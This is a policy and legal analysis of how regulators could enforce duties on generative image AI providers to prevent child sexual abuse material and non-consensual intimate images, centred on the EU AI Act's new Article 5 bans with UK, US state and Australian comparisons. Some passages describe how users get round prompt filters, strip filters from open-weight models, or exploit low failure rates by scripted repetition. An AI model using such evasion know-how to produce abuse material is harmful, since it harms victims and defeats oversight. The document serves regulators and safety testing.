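# Auditable safety-by-design duties for generative AI: how regulators could enforce a duty to prevent abuse material

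## Abuse material, image generators and the companies behind them

Generative AI systems make new images, video, sound or text on request. Some people use the image systems to make sexual pictures of children, or of adults without their consent. Lawmakers in several countries have responded with new rules that require the companies that build or supply these systems to put in safeguards against that use. The European Union's rule, a prohibition in its AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026. To enforce such a rule, a regulator has to determine whether a company has complied, which is difficult partly because the obvious check, trying to make the system produce the material, can itself be a crime.

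### What counts as abuse material

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, is material that shows the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a person under 18. Non-consensual intimate material is a realistic intimate or sexual depiction of an identifiable person, made or shared without their consent. "Abuse material" covers both.

Automated filters face different problems with CSAM and with non-consensual intimate images (NCII) of adults. For CSAM, consent is irrelevant but age matters, and because an invented person has no real age, a filter can judge only how old they look. For images of adults, what matters is whether the person is real and recognisable and whether they consented, and the image itself doesn't show consent. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study of British and US law led from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points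 out that existing guidance does not specify how close a likeness must be to count as recognisable, or which features count.

An image can be CSAM even if no child was photographed. In England and Wales, a 1978 statute covers any indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, including photorealistic AI output, and a 2009 statute covers cartoons and other unrealistic images. US federal law is narrower. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that the Constitution protects purely synthetic imagery unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child, and Congress rewrote the federal ban around obscenity the following year. A wholly invented image that is clearly illegal in England and Wales may therefore be open to legal dispute in the United States.

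One reason to cover synthetic images is that many of them have a real victim. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline with legal permission to view and assess CSAM, has found image models that offenders trained on photographs of known victims. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a woman now in her twenties whose childhood abuse images offenders still use in this way. Another reason is that if prosecutors always had to prove that a real child was involved, they would struggle with genuine photographs too. IWF's analysts can often recognise a realistic picture as synthetic only because they know the child and know that the event never happened. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that the volume of synthetic pictures makes it harder for police to find the children who need rescuing.

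IWF also argues that viewing the material raises the risk of contact offending, and cites a 2021 survey of CSAM users on the dark web in which 37% said they had sought contact with a child after viewing it. This evidence is weaker because the answers were self-reported, the survey predates realistic AI imagery, and it doesn't show that viewing the material caused respondents to seek contact. According to IWF, there is no evidence for the rival claim that synthetic images give offenders a harmless substitute.

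### How an image generator works, and where a safeguard can sit

To train an image generator, a developer first gathers a very large set of captioned pictures, mostly by scraping the web. In a diffusion model, a common design, the training program adds random noise to the pictures and the model learns to remove it, with the captions as hints. What the model learns is stored in its weights, the huge collection of numbers that training adjusts. When a user types a request (a prompt), the system cuts it into small pieces called tokens and turns those into numbers. It then starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps, steering each step towards the prompt, until a new picture is left.

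Editing differs mainly in that it starts from a photograph the user uploads. The model regenerates part of the photograph, or all of it in another style. "Nudification" means using such techniques to remove or alter the clothing in an innocent picture. The likeness comes from the upload, so the model can do this to a person who is not in its training data.

Kale and Portnoff's group, from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, describes the usual measures a developer can take at several stages. Before training, a developer can skip websites that host CSAM, compare the remaining images with lists of known abuse images, and screen them with classifiers, which are models that estimate whether an image or text belongs to a category. Some developers also remove adult sexual content, because a model can combine two things it learned from separate images (concept composition),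 so deleting every known abuse image does not by itself remove its ability to make new ones. The developer can later train the model further, either to teach it to refuse or to try to erase a concept from its weights.

The next safeguards are in the product around the model. One classifier can check the prompt before the model generates an image, and another can check the output before the user sees it. The system can also watermark the output, which doesn't prevent abuse but may help investigators trace an image to the model that made it. The company can log attempts to make abuse material, suspend the users responsible, report them and direct them to help. App stores, search engines and sites that host models for download can refuse to carry models built for abuse. Kale and colleagues note that text-to-image models are particularly vulnerable to disguised requests, so a prompt filter alone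 offers little protection.

These safeguards may not all be in place when someone enters a prompt, depending on how that person accesses the model. The model is the trained weights, and the system is the product built around them, including its interface, filters and rules. In a hosted service, a company keeps the weights on its own servers and gives people access through a website, an app or a programming interface. The company sees the prompts, can change a filter quickly, and controls everything until the image leaves its servers.

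An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer chose the training data and any refusal training, but the prompt and output filters are separate software that the person running the model can leave out. The developer cannot see how the downloaded model is used. People can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to specialise it. A LoRA adapter is a small add-on file that holds such a change and can be shared separately from the model. Whoever makes a fine-tuned copy decides what it does, and the original developer may never learn that it exists.

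Lawyers distinguish between a provider, which places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, and a deployer, which uses it. One firm may train a model, a second may build an editing app on top of it, and a third may offer the app to its customers. It can therefore be hard to identify a single "maker".

IWF's analysts have seen users of dark web forums warn each other against cloud services because the activity is traceable, and Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models. The most committed offenders therefore avoid the services whose safeguards a regulator could inspect most easily. But many other people use hosted services and apps, including teenagers who make fake nudes of their classmates.

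### Hash matching and its blind spot

The lists of known abuse images consist of hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. The same file always gives the same code, so a company can compare its files with the list without holding any illegal pictures. In the United States the main list comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that also runs the CyberTipline, the national reporting centre for child sexual exploitation. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before they add its hash, and by the end of 2025 they had shared more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, all of which had volunteered.

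The simplest hashes no longer match if a single pixel changes. Scanning tools therefore often use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The operator has to choose how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures, so it helps to have a person check the matches. Amazon says human reviewers do this for its photo storage service.

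Hash matching works well against old material that keeps circulating. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025, only 48% were unique. But it misses newly generated images, because the list holds only images that an analyst has already seen. It can still keep known images out of the training data, block a known image that a user uploads for editing, and catch a generated image once an analyst has added it to the list. To catch a generated image the first time, a company needs a classifier, which sometimes makes mistakes.

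### How much material there is

In 2025 IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*. It found another 82 unrealistic items that UK law also prohibits. Video accounts for the growth, with 13 AI videos found in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. IWF put 65% of the 2025 AI videos in Category A, the most extreme class under UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos that did not involve AI.

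*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF counted 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025. The new figures exclude video, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). If the 2024 and 2025 totals are comparable, the 40% rise starts from a low year, because still images fell from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to 4,512 in 2025. Even so, 6,310 images in six months is well above the 2024 pace.

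Under-18s in Britain are also reporting more sexual images of themselves that they believe are fake. They sent 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these fakes may have been made without AI.

IWF's staff handled 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery of every kind in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Reports and images are different units, so dividing the number of AI images by this figure would not give the AI share, but IWF calls that share comparatively small. The image counts also don't show how many victims there are, because the same child may appear many times, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Analysts can count only what they can find, and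 much of what offenders make on their own computers and share over encrypted channels goes undetected.

The American figures are far larger and much easier to misread. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, 4,700 CyberTipline reports had a link to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure breaks down roughly as follows.

| Subject of the report, 2025 | Number of reports |
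|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in training data, from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in training data, from other companies | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded file and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, no text prompt included | over 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | over 3,000 |
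| Some link to AI, role unclear | over 133,000 |

Nearly three quarters of the total came from Amazon scanning its own training data. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, explains how the confusion arose in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. The reporting form had a single checkbox marked "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it for every hash match in its training data. Amazon says that none of this material was AI-generated. It had also deliberately set a loose threshold, which produced many false positives, so an unknown share of the reports did not concern CSAM. For months, newspapers and a Senate press release treated the number as evidence of a wave of synthetic images. Kale and colleagues repeat the mistake in the research literature, citing more than 440,000 reports of "AI-generated material" for the first half of 2025. By Pfefferkorn's account, Amazon filed 380,000 of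 the 485,000 reports in that period.

Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM are "very low-volume", which now looks too optimistic. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC still counts more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate such material. Most of these fall in the category of engaging with or altering an existing file, and do not establish that a new image was produced. Although the checkbox overstated the problem, the reporting companies' own labelling understated it. NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies had flagged only about 11,000.

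The Amazon episode should make regulators uncomfortable because it shows that incident counts alone are a poor guide to which company is being careful. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) that the volume of material Amazon found raised questions about where the data came from and what safeguards were in place. Those questions were fair, but the scan was itself a safeguard, and a company that scanned nothing would have had nothing to report. Outsiders also could not check the matches, because Amazon's reports left out both the files and their hashes.

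### From removing images to designing systems

Until recently the law dealt with abuse material by prosecuting the people who made, kept or shared it and by requiring online platforms to report it or take it down. US companies must report CSAM once they become aware of it, and under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 platforms have 48 hours to act on a valid removal request. NCMEC sent platforms more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and removal took 2.6 days on average. These measures apply only after an image exists, when other people may already have copied it.

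Safety by design means building protection in before release and keeping it working afterwards. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), the IWF calls for compulsory tests before a system reaches the market, built-in measures that make abuse technically harder, strong moderation, and hash lists to clean training data. It also insists that permitting companies to test differs from requiring them to.

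Some newer criminal laws apply to toolmakers. England and Wales now ban image generators made with the intention of producing CSAM, and Texas bans AI systems developed with that sole intent. Such laws suit an app built to undress people in images, but not a general-purpose image service whose owner has no such intent but has taken few precautions. A design duty fills that gap because it covers the precautions the owner takes.

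A design duty also changes what counts as evidence. A prosecutor has a file and a suspect, and someone enforcing a removal rule has a web address and a deadline. A design duty is meant to stop images from being made at all, so the evidence has to show what the system can produce, how hard a user must work to produce it, and what the company did about it. Any of these may change when the system is updated.

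One objection is that focusing on technical safeguards creates a false sense that the problem is solvable, and draws effort away from education, victim support and policing. Kale and colleagues take this seriously and answer that policy and technical work have to go together. IWF made a similar point to the EU in March 2026, two months after the outcry over the Grok AI tool, when a temporary rule that let platforms scan voluntarily for CSAM was about to expire. It argued that stronger laws against generating the material mean nothing if the systems that detect and remove it are switched off. IWF's argument seems right, if a little overstated. A duty on makers comes too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so the response to those still depends mostly on older methods such as detection and removal.

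## What the law requires of the provider

The rules legislators have written for makers of image generators take four main forms, which differ in what an authority must prove. Under a purpose ban, it must prove that the provider built the tool to make abuse material. Under a product ban, it must prove only that the tool makes the forbidden images, whatever the provider's aims. A process duty requires the provider to take certain steps, such as assessing risks and testing its models, and the authority checks whether it took them. Under a safeguards duty, the authority must prove that the provider's protection against misuse was not good enough.

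Each form has a weakness. A purpose ban doesn't cover a company that is merely careless. A strict product ban would outlaw nearly every capable image generator, since a determined user can usually get something past the filters. A company can complete every step of a process duty and still release a system that digitally undresses people on request. A safeguards duty fits the harm best, but someone has to define what counts as "good enough". The EU combined a purpose ban with a safeguards duty, and most of the difficulty in enforcing that combination will be in deciding what a few words mean.

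### What the EU prohibits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's consent. Consent must be explicit and cover the generation itself, so agreeing to pose for the original photograph is not enough.

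Point (bb) concerns systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, as defined in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. That definition includes people who merely appear to be children, whether or not anyone can identify them, but it covers only visual material and live performances. A sexual audio clip that imitates a real, recognisable child would therefore have to fall under point (ba).

Recital 12, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, clarifies the scope of point (ba). "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, not to the scene, so a convincing nude of a real politician on the moon would count, but cartoons and physically impossible bodies would not. Under a new paragraph 1b, someone who brightens an existing intimate picture or changes its background is not "manipulating" it if the edit exposes nothing more and doesn't change the sexual activity shown.

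Neither point stops a company from developing a capable model, because the prohibited acts are placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written before the amendment, likewise notes that Article 5 as a whole prohibits practices rather than technology, and that it can cover general-purpose systems. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from the international association of abuse-reporting hotlines, adds that the rules bind providers outside the EU if they place their systems on the EU market. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making abuse material, so an accidental output is not an offence by the deployer.

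Paragraph 1a narrows the prohibition for providers to two situations. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to make abuse material. The second is when abuse material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that a user can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse.

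### Intended purpose

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation. An authority can therefore often establish the purpose without generating any images. It can save the app's store listing and adverts, and record any button for removing clothes in the interface. Internal plans or fine-tuning data that show the same purpose strengthen the case. Once the authority has proved the purpose, the quality of the safeguards no longer matters.

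Under recital 12, a system intended for "material falling under this prohibition" that depicts adults in intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. Read literally, that makes little sense, because Article 5 already bans systems intended for non-consensual material, even if they have a consent procedure. The sentence presumably concerns services that make explicit images of consenting adults. For those, an authority would look for a record of consent from the person depicted, because a box ticked by the uploader doesn't show that the person agreed.

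### A foreseeable and reproducible outcome

Most image services have no such purpose, so the authority has to prove the elements of the safeguards duty instead. Foreseeability is an objective test of what a careful provider would have expected, so a provider cannot defend itself by claiming it never thought of the problem. The article ties foreseeability to the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities. Useful evidence would include a feature that edits uploaded photographs of people, training data that contains both pornography and pictures of children, earlier complaints, and results from the provider's own red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).

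Public events can also make misuse foreseeable. *Nudifier-Verbot* (Köver, 2026) reports that early in 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made large numbers of sexualised deepfakes, including some of children. After that, a company that lets people edit photographs of one another would struggle to call such misuse unforeseeable.

"Reproducible" is harder to interpret. Each picture starts from random noise, so the same prompt normally gives a different result, and the word can't sensibly require an identical image. It more plausibly means that a second tester who follows the first tester's record, using the same system version, settings and method, again gets material of the prohibited kind. Repeating the test would show whether a result is reproducible, although for CSAM only people with legal permission can do this. Paragraph 1a sets no minimum success rate.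 A method that works nine times in ten is reproducible on any reading, and one that worked once and never again is not, but the article leaves open everything in between.

The outcome must also be available "without requiring significant technical modification", which an authority would show with a record of what the user did. Rewording a prompt, spreading a request over several messages or moving a slider is not a modification, but fine-tuning the model is surely a significant one. An authority will nearly always be able to prove this element for a hosted service. The doubtful cases involve open-weight models, where a user might only delete a line of code that calls a filter, or add somebody else's LoRA adapter.

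### Reasonable and adequate safeguards

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards. Data cleaning and refusal training change the model itself. The others belong mainly to the product around it: safe prompt design and output controls, runtime prompt guardrails, content classification and filtering, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and a way for people to report misuse and get a response. If a provider keeps control of the system through a platform or web interface, the measures could also include tracking and reporting misuse, within privacy law.

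The recital introduces the list with "could include", so an authority can't prove a breach just by showing that one item is missing. A provider also can't prove compliance by having every item, because a filter that catches almost nothing would still count as one of them.

Recital 12 sets separate tests for "reasonable" and "adequate" safeguards. Safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system, which leaves room to expect more from a large hosted service than from a small tool with few functions. They are adequate if they both align with state-of-the-art measures and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of abuse material, even when people misuse the system or get round its protections in foreseeable ways.

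An authority could check alignment with the state of the art by comparing the provider's measures with those of similar services and with published research. This would be a poor test on its own. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block prompts for nude or sexual pictures of people, but that users can get round these blocks. If matching common practice were enough, a weakness shared by the whole industry would be lawful. The other condition prevents that because it concerns results. To check it, the authority needs to know how often the complete system, with its safeguards on, still produces prohibited material when testers try the known ways round them.

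Paragraph 1a requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, while under recital 12 it is enough to "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A provider will prefer the recital, but a victim's lawyer will cite the article and the long-standing position of the EU's Court of Justice, stated in *Nilsson* (1998), that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify a departure from the provisions themselves. A court seems most likely to reconcile the texts by reading "reliably" as "dependably, though not perfectly", since nobody knows how to build a general image system that never fails, and the regulation clearly doesn't ban all such systems. An authority would still have no numerical threshold to apply.

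The duty to correct misuse is much easier to check. The article covers "observed or reported misuse", and recital 12 extends this to cases where someone has bypassed the safeguards. The authority needs a dated report, a record of what the provider did next, and a repeat test to see whether the method still works. It could also file a report itself and time the response. Paragraph 1a sets no deadline, unlike the US removal law, so the authority would have to argue about what delay is reasonable. On the natural reading, a provider must both prevent misuse and correct it, so it would fall short if it had good filters but ignored complaints, or if it responded quickly to complaints but had released a system with no filters.

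Paragraph 1a contains no duty to test, keep logs or document anything. The AI Act does require providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, but an image generator is not high-risk merely because people can misuse it. A provider could therefore comply with Article 5 without a single test record, as long as its safeguards worked. The word "demonstrably" in recital 12 gives an authority a decent argument against a provider with no evidence, but a recital can't create a record-keeping duty that the article lacks. This defect makes the rule harder to enforce, because the authority has to prove that something was missing and the provider holds most of the evidence.

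### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has drafted guidelines on how the two new bans apply. It published the draft on 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect, and will accept comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026). The guidelines complement the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the older prohibitions in Article 5.

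The European Commission describes the 2025 guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice. But national authorities in 27 countries have to apply the same words, and worked examples of a "significant" modification or an "adequate" filter would make it less likely that the same app is legal in one country and illegal in another. A provider that followed the final guidelines would have a good argument that it acted reasonably, but it would not have immunity, and an authority that relied on them could still lose in court.

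The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, which gave companies a little over four months to adapt their systems. For at least the first five weeks of the ban, they will have only a draft to guide them.

### Three products under this wording

A nudification app is an easy case when the provider advertises it as one, because the authority can prove the purpose from the provider's own material. A more careful operator might call the product a swimwear try-on tool and ban nudity in its terms of use. Recital 12 exempts try-on applications only if they leave intimate parts covered or the depicted person has explicitly consented. If the tool undresses strangers whenever a user picks the smallest garment, the authority can rely on the safeguards duty instead, because the outcome is foreseeable, anyone can repeat it, and the terms of use do not prevent it. If the app also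 accepts photographs of children, no form of consent can exempt it.

The wording is hard to apply to the general image editor. Suppose its filters stop almost every attempt to make a sexual image of a real person, but one in a thousand succeeds. The editor has no unlawful purpose, the misuse is foreseeable and users do not modify it. The dispute is about what "reproducible" and "reliably" mean.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at one in a thousand, a user who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of getting an image. After 1,000 tries the chance is 63%, and after 3,000 it is 95%. Few people would make 3,000 attempts by hand, but a script could, unless the provider limits or suspends accounts after repeated refusals. An authority therefore can't judge a failure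 rate without knowing how many tries the service allows. A million attempts spread over all users would also yield about a thousand images.

An overall failure rate can hide a phrasing that reliably produces prohibited images. Suppose two editors each produce 100 prohibited images in 100,000 test attempts. The first editor's failures are scattered, and no prompt works twice. The second editor's failures all come from a single phrasing that testers tried 125 times, so anyone who learns that phrasing succeeds four times in five. Only the second editor clearly produces a reproducible outcome, and if its provider knows about the phrasing and leaves it working, the provider also fails the duty to correct misuse. It is therefore more sensible to read "reproducible" in paragraph 1a as applying to each method of attack rather than to the overall rate. On that reading, the first editor probably complies,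 provided that its safeguards match the state of the art.

If a general chatbot fails the test, the law, as Köver explains it, bans only the part of the system that generates the prohibited content. A company might therefore be able to switch off photo editing and keep the rest running.

A medical imaging tool may generate realistic pictures of a patient's breasts or genitals. Recital 12 names anatomical simulations and mammograms as lawful where the patient has explicitly consented, and it allows exceptional use by medical professionals when a patient can't consent, for instance in an emergency. That exception appears only in the recital. Point (ba) requires explicit consent and has no exception for medicine, so a hospital relying on that exception would need a court to read the article generously. A court very probably would, but the legislators could have avoided the question by putting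 the exception in the article.

The law is clearer for children's medicine. The 2011 directive covers depictions of a child's sexual organs only if they serve primarily sexual purposes, so a surgeon's simulation falls outside the definition of CSAM. The provider still has to consider misuse if the tool accepts any photograph and any written instruction. Restricting access to verified clinical staff would be one of the recital's "usage restrictions", and it might well be the most reasonable measure for such a specialised product.

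### How other countries' duties compare

The United Kingdom uses criminal offences that depend on a tool's purpose. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a CSAM image generator, meaning something made or adapted for creating such images. Separate offences cover nudification tools, which the law calls "purported intimate image generators". The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is non-statutory guidance for police on those offences. Because the CSAM offences cover adapted tools, prosecutors can pursue a person who fine-tunes an ordinary model for abuse, but the offences do not cover the ordinary model's developer.

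Companies as well as individuals can be criminally liable. The same British Act extends a rule under which an organisation is guilty if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their authority. In the EU, a breach of Article 5 normally leads to an administrative fine. The regulation also allows for penalties of a criminal nature in some member states, which must not punish the same conduct twice. INHOPE reports that the European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional agreement in June 2026 to revise the 2011 directive, and that the revised criminal rules address AI systems "specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM". The agreement still needs formal adoption, and each country must then write it into national law.

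It makes sense that criminal laws focus on purpose, because prison is easier to justify for someone who set out to build an abuse tool than for an engineer whose filter turned out to be too weak. But prosecutors then have to prove what the maker was trying to do, usually beyond reasonable doubt.

In three American states, the reach of the law depends heavily on its exact wording. The Texas ban applies to distributors as well as developers, covers unlawful sexual deepfakes as well as CSAM, and carries civil penalties, but it requires "sole intent". A developer can easily contest that by pointing to one genuine lawful use, so the law will rarely catch anyone except the most blatant operators. Tennessee made it a felony to produce, distribute or possess technology "specifically designed" to create AI-generated CSAM. An expert can examine how a tool is built, and a token lawful feature would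 not obviously exempt it. Minnesota's nudification law comes closest to a product ban. It forbids whoever controls a website or app to let people use it to nudify an image of an identifiable person, so the state doesn't have to prove why the operator built it.

Australia relies mostly on process. Its industry standard for a broad group of internet services, in force since December 2024, includes a category for high-impact generative AI. A service falls into this category because of what users can generate with it, such as pornography, regardless of the provider's aims. The provider must regularly review and test its models for the risk of being used to make CSAM, then adjust the models and add protections. An official can ask for the test records, and a company that has none is in breach, even if nobody can show that its system ever produced an illegal image. Paragraph 1a of the EU's article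 lacks this. However, a provider might test diligently and adjust its model a little each time while the results stay poor.

| Law | Form of duty | What the authority must prove | Main type of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, intended purpose | Purpose ban | The provider intended the system to make abuse material | Administrative |
| EU, inadequate safeguards | Safeguards duty | Foreseeable, reproducible output without significant modification, and inadequate safeguards | Administrative |
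| United Kingdom, CSAM generators | Purpose ban | Someone made or adapted the tool for creating CSAM | Criminal |
| Texas | Purpose ban | Unlawful images were the developer's or distributor's sole aim | Civil |
| Tennessee | Purpose ban, judged by design | The technology's specific design is for making CSAM | Criminal |
| Minnesota | Product ban | The operator let people nudify images of identifiable persons | Civil |
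| Australia | Mainly a process duty | The provider did not assess, test or adjust as required | Civil |

Another approach, "failure to prevent" liability, would shift the burden of proof. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that EU law acts only after the harm, and recommends this liability, on the British model, for businesses that support deepfake tools, such as app stores, payment providers and web hosts. The study searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men to deepfake pornography.

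Britain's Bribery Act 2010 shows how such liability works. If someone acting for a company pays a bribe, the company is guilty unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. If the same rule applied to an image generator, the authority would have to prove only that the service had produced an illegal image. The company would have to present its test results and logs to defend itself. That would largely solve the evidence problem in the EU's wording. But any provider of a general image system could have to justify itself after a single failure, which would be a heavy burden for a small firm and a strong reason to block anything doubtful.

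### Are the terms too vague?

A provider could fairly complain that "reasonable", "adequate", "reliably" and "significant" are matters of degree. It has to decide before release whether its filters are good enough, and it learns the answer only if an authority or court disagrees. The penalties are large, and the provider's claim to fair warning becomes stronger if a member state gives them a criminal character. Vague terms can also favour the strongest companies, which can afford lawyers to argue for years about what "adequate" means.

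Defenders of open wording reply that the law routinely uses such standards. Drivers must take reasonable care, and manufacturers must sell safe products, although no statute lists every dangerous act. A fixed list of filters would become outdated, and attackers could use it to learn exactly what to evade. Recital 12 narrows the meaning, and the guidelines should narrow it further.

This reply works better for "reasonable", which courts are used to defining case by case, than for "reliably". Two honest experts could run the same tests, agree that a system fails once in 5,000 attempts, and still disagree about whether it is lawful, because the regulation doesn't specify which rate is acceptable or what kind of attempt to count. Resolving this requires a test standard with a stated threshold, which a non-binding document can supply for practical purposes even if the Court of Justice has the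 last word. The vagueness hurts enforcement at least as much as it hurts providers, since an authority that can't say what rate is too high will hesitate to bring any but the obvious cases.

Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch, a German civil society group, has warned against holding developers who publish their models liable for every conceivable misuse by third parties, saying this would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few large companies. In Köver's account, the answer is that anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards from such a model counts as the maker of a new system and is liable for it.

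### Does the duty burden lawful images?

Plenty of nude and sexual imagery is legal, including art, sex education, satire and pornography made with consent. According to Recital 14, the prohibitions interfere with freedom of expression but are proportionate, because point (ba) covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people made without their consent, and providers of general systems need only reasonable and adequate safeguards.

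That answer explains what the law punishes better than it predicts what companies will do. Because a picture doesn't show whether its subject consented, the cheapest way to comply is to refuse all nudity and much that resembles it. An artist whose harmless prompt is refused has no claim under Article 5, because paragraph 1a contains no duty to avoid blocking too much. The only limit on overblocking is the word "reasonable", which a provider might cite to defend a lighter filter but has little commercial reason to use. An authority could reduce the damage by recording wrongful refusals as well as failures to block whenever it tests a system.

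In the United States the objection has constitutional force. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the 2002 decision that protects most purely synthetic imagery, an adult entertainment trade association challenged a 1996 federal ban on images that only "appear to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court had earlier allowed bans on CSAM because making it requires the abuse of a child. The majority reasoned that a computer-generated picture records no crime and that producing it involves no victim. The government argued that such pictures encourage abusers and make it harder to prosecute people for genuine photographs. The Court found the link to later abuse too indirect, and held that the state may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech.

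An American copy of point (bb) would conflict with this decision, because the EU's definition includes invented children and doesn't depend on obscenity. Part of the decision's reasoning is dated, though. The majority assumed that no real child was involved in making a virtual image, but offenders now train models on photographs of known victims. It also assumed that virtual images indistinguishable from real ones would drive the real ones off the market, but the IWF knows of no evidence that synthetic images work as a harmless substitute. These points don't overturn the precedent, but they give a future court reasons to distinguish it, at least for models trained on images of real children being abused.

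A defender of a design duty could also argue that it regulates product design rather than speech. An American court might not accept that, since forcing a company to filter images also burdens the images. A US legislator would be safer limiting the duty to obscene material and depictions of real, identifiable people. In *Ashcroft*, the Court did not rule on the part of the 1996 law that covered innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual, and it noted that such images affect the interests of real children. The narrower duty would still cover nudification but would exclude some images of wholly invented children that the EU's rule includes.

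## Who may lawfully test

The direct way to measure how often a system produces CSAM is to try to generate some, which is a crime in most countries if the attempt succeeds. Even testers who hope the safeguards will hold could commit an offence if they "inadvertently created criminal imagery" (IWF, 2025). A careful company therefore has a reason not to test its system this way, even though offenders try to generate CSAM all the time.

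Testing whether a system will produce intimate images of adults is much less of a legal problem. Both the EU prohibition and the British offence of creating such images depend on a lack of consent, so a tester can recruit adult volunteers who explicitly agree and try to make the system undress their photographs. This is a fair test because a filter can't detect whether the person in the picture agreed. Nobody can consent on a child's behalf, so the legal difficulty mainly concerns CSAM.

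### What each group may do

Kale and colleagues set out what four groups can legally do with CSAM, mostly from an American point of view.

| Group | Access CSAM | Use hash lists | Train models on CSAM | Generate CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
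| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers may work with CSAM only in limited cases, mostly to detect it. A company may sometimes turn CSAM found on its own platform into embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise an image) and train a detector on those. To access the material directly, it would have to work with a hotline or the police. Hotlines can store the material and give other organisations restricted access to it, but they can't check whether a model can generate more.

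The police are left to test AI models, but they may lack the money or technical expertise, according to Kale and colleagues. The engineers who know a model best can't lawfully run the most direct test, which is to try to generate abuse material with it. Developers in the United States report either testing with lawful substitutes for that material or avoiding the subject.

The table does not include regulators. In Britain, the *Online Safety Act 2023* already provides a defence for staff of the communications regulator, Ofcom, and people assisting it, if they make an indecent image of a child for its online safety work. Ofcom could therefore test a service, or hire someone to do so, without waiting for the newer and broader British scheme.

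### The British testing defence

British law also has an older defence for a person who needs to make an indecent image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could try to rely on it, but only after a prosecution had begun, and would then have to persuade a court that making the image was necessary. Few company lawyers would approve a test on that basis. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

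Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence can cover testing to investigate whether somebody made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, which suits a fine-tuned model found on an offenders' forum. It can also cover testing to find out whether a tool can create such material, whatever its maker intended, which suits an ordinary image service.

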